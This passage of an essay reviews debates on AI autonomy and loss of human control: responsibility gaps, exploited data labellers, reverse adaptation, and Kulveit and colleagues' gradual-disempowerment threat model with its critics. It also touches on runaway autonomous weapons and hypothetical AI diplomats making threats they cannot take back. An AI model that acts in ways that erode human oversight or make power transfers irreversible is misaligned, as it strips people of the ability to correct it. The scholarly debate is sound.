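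Johnson's own objection is that the argument for a responsibility gap conflates two decisions. People who decide to release a machine that nobody can understand or control need not also accept that nobody will answer for what it does. Johnson describes accountability as a relationship in which someone owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court or the public, that can ask questions and impose consequences. When many people contribute to a machine, each can answer for a part, such as the design, the components or the instructions. A responsibility gap could still occur, but only if people allowed it.

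Johnson says that a technology for which no human can be responsible is "not an incoherent concept", only a misguided one. This claim is about blame, not about machines with their own purposes, but it fits badly with the argument that a machine outside human direction is incoherent. If all machines were under human direction by definition, nobody would need to decide who should be responsible for machines that aren't.

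Mueller makes the same point about blame more bluntly. He accepts that an autonomous weapon can get out of control and kill people nobody meant to kill, but says this is no different from a runaway train. He holds the people who programmed and deployed the weapon responsible, and thinks that worrying about AI getting out of control distracts from them. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows why control matters. Railways have automatic brakes because holding someone responsible for a runaway train doesn't stop it.

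### The people who label the data

Talk of AI autonomy hides the people behind the systems, some of whom have more reason to complain than to be blamed. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) describes the workers who label images for self-driving cars, write model answers for chatbots and remove violent material from training data. In International Labour Organization surveys conducted in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023, workers in Kenya earned $1.10 an hour. In India, those at outsourcing companies earned $2.20 an hour and those on online platforms earned $3.90. More than half of the Indian workers and up to half of the Kenyan workers had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

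Companies expect some content moderators to complete a task every 50 seconds, or 576 in an eight-hour shift, and many of those tasks involve looking at something horrible. Rani and Williams report cases of insomnia and panic attacks, and say that non-disclosure agreements can prevent workers from seeing a doctor the company has not approved. They want AI companies to disclose where their training data come from and to accept independent audits of working conditions, much as sellers of fair-trade coffee do.

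Rani and Williams are right that AI does not make itself. Some of its operational autonomy is also exaggerated, since people help self-driving cars remotely in real time. But their evidence also shows that people can put a lot of work into a system without gaining control over it. A woman in Kenya who labels street scenes for a self-driving car is part of the AI system by Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, but she has very little say in how the car will behave.

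Her working conditions may also make the system less predictable. Rushed workers make mistakes, and companies sometimes save money by having people with no medical training label medical images. Rani and Williams use the term "data cascades" for errors like these that get worse as they pass through later stages of development. A diagnostic program could learn to overlook a tumour because an untrained worker labelled images in a hurry.

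### When people's ends change to suit their means

People can also lose control while every machine does exactly what its operator wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who controls his fields well will still go hungry if he can't cook. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough to keep them from their goals. If every shop in a town accepts payment only through an app, nobody can buy bread when the app fails.

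The definition covers both setting goals and achieving them, and some earlier critics of technology worried most about the first. Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods people adopt for efficiency, including machines, office procedures and propaganda. He thought that when one method is measurably more efficient than the others, people no longer really choose it, because anyone who refuses it will fall behind.

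Langdon Winner, who found the idea of autonomous technology bizarre but took it seriously, called one form of this "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Suppose a school buys a computerised reading test that can mark only multiple-choice answers, so teachers spend more time on multiple-choice questions. Ten years later the school describes a high score as good reading, and hardly any pupils finish a book, although nobody decided to give up on books. Winner thought that large organisations do something similar when they look for new missions to suit the equipment they already own, or encourage the public to need what they supply.

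Reverse adaptation poses a problem for the incoherence argument even if the argument's premises are true. The testing software has a function that comes from people, and it performs that function perfectly. But it cannot fail to serve people's purposes, because those purposes have moved toward what it can do. A guarantee that machines will always serve human purposes is less reassuring if machines can change those purposes.

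Not every such change is a loss. Recorded music, for example, led people to want record collections, which few can have wanted before. The school differs from the record collector because its staff would probably object if they saw what had happened. A good test of reverse adaptation may be whether people would still endorse the new end once they saw how they came to have it.

### Gradual disempowerment

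Kulveit and colleagues develop this kind of worry into an argument about AI. They first claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They think a more important reason is that these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of the economy's output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. To make money, a company therefore usually has to hire people and sell them something they want.

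If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps people to make or check its decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Owners who would rather keep their staff may not be able to afford it. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so firms respond less to demand from people and more to demand from other automated firms.

Governments have less reason to look after their citizens if most of their revenue comes from AI companies instead of people. Suppose a government gets £90 of every £100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and spends £5 on schools. Closing the schools would save £5 but eventually reduce that £90 by a tenth, or £9, so even a government that cared only about money would keep them. If people provided only £10 of every £100, and AI companies the rest, closing the schools would save £5 and lose £1. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states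 that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They add that even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and that automated forces would not refuse.

They make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems came to produce and pass on most culture, a belief could spread widely even if it was disastrous for people.

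Each change also makes the others worse. Companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying for more of it. Attempts to repair one system may put more strain on another. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, for example, people depend more on the state just as it depends less on them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but steadily lose influence. In the worse one, automated industries outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to get what they need to live.

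The argument depends on AI systems being good at their jobs, but not on any of them having an unintended goal or resisting correction. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can occur even while each system does what its operators specified. The invoice agent could do what its publisher wants and still contribute to the drift, if the publisher used to employ someone to chase invoices.

### Whether people would let it happen

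Many people would presumably object to losing their jobs, schools and influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas in the past people have organised, gone on strike and passed laws. Jedlička also argues that people respond to expectations as well as events. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a panic that ruins it, and the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause a major social conflict before such AI exists.

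Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, so a state can keep caring about its citizens after losing a financial reason to do so. This is a good reply to the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that it is. They think people can still intervene, and suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets.

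They answer the point about resistance by saying that it depends on the bargaining power people would be losing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, which would no longer be true if AI could do their work. Opposition would therefore work best early on, when people still have most of their bargaining power but the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's point about expectations helps here, because people who fear a future harm may act before it arrives.

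*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that was properly aligned with our interests might run things better. It could even increase our effective control, as a good doctor gives a patient more control over an illness. The comparison seems right as long as the patient can change doctors, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a transfer of power that people could not reverse if they came to regret it.

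The same critique suggests that people could deal with these problems as they emerge. That would be easier than responding to a sudden takeover, but it requires people and countries to act together, even though each may gain by automating faster than its neighbours. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they might also compete to make threats they could not take back, or reject every treaty because they could see how it might eventually be used against them. The co-author is unsure which would happen.

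### Traffic jams and invisible hands

Mueller distinguishes three orders of control. First-order control keeps a single thing to its purpose, as when a missile homes in on the target its user chose. Second-order control arises without anyone directing it, as many people or organisations pursue their own purposes, and produces things like prices, languages and laws. Third-order control is public policy, in which people deliberately try to change the results. Mueller thinks AI extends human intelligence into the first two orders without adding new purposes to either. If each machine does what its operator wants, then any order or disorder among the machines has social causes, which we should look for in our laws and incentives.

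The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* takes a similar view. It argues that thinking of large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error, and compares the models to markets and bureaucracies. But people have complained for centuries that markets and bureaucracies are out of control, and hardly any of them thought that a market had a mind. A system without a mind can still produce results nobody wants, as a traffic jam does even though every driver controls their own car.

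Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since their argument is also about incentives and institutions. They disagree with Mueller about how well third-order control will work. Mueller admits that such control is indirect and limited by ignorance and self-interest, but he points out that treaties and political institutions have so far managed the risks of nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken public policy itself, because officials will rely on AI to draft and interpret laws while governments rely less on their citizens. For example, a driver tired of traffic can vote for a better bus service, which works well enough as long as the council still needs her vote.
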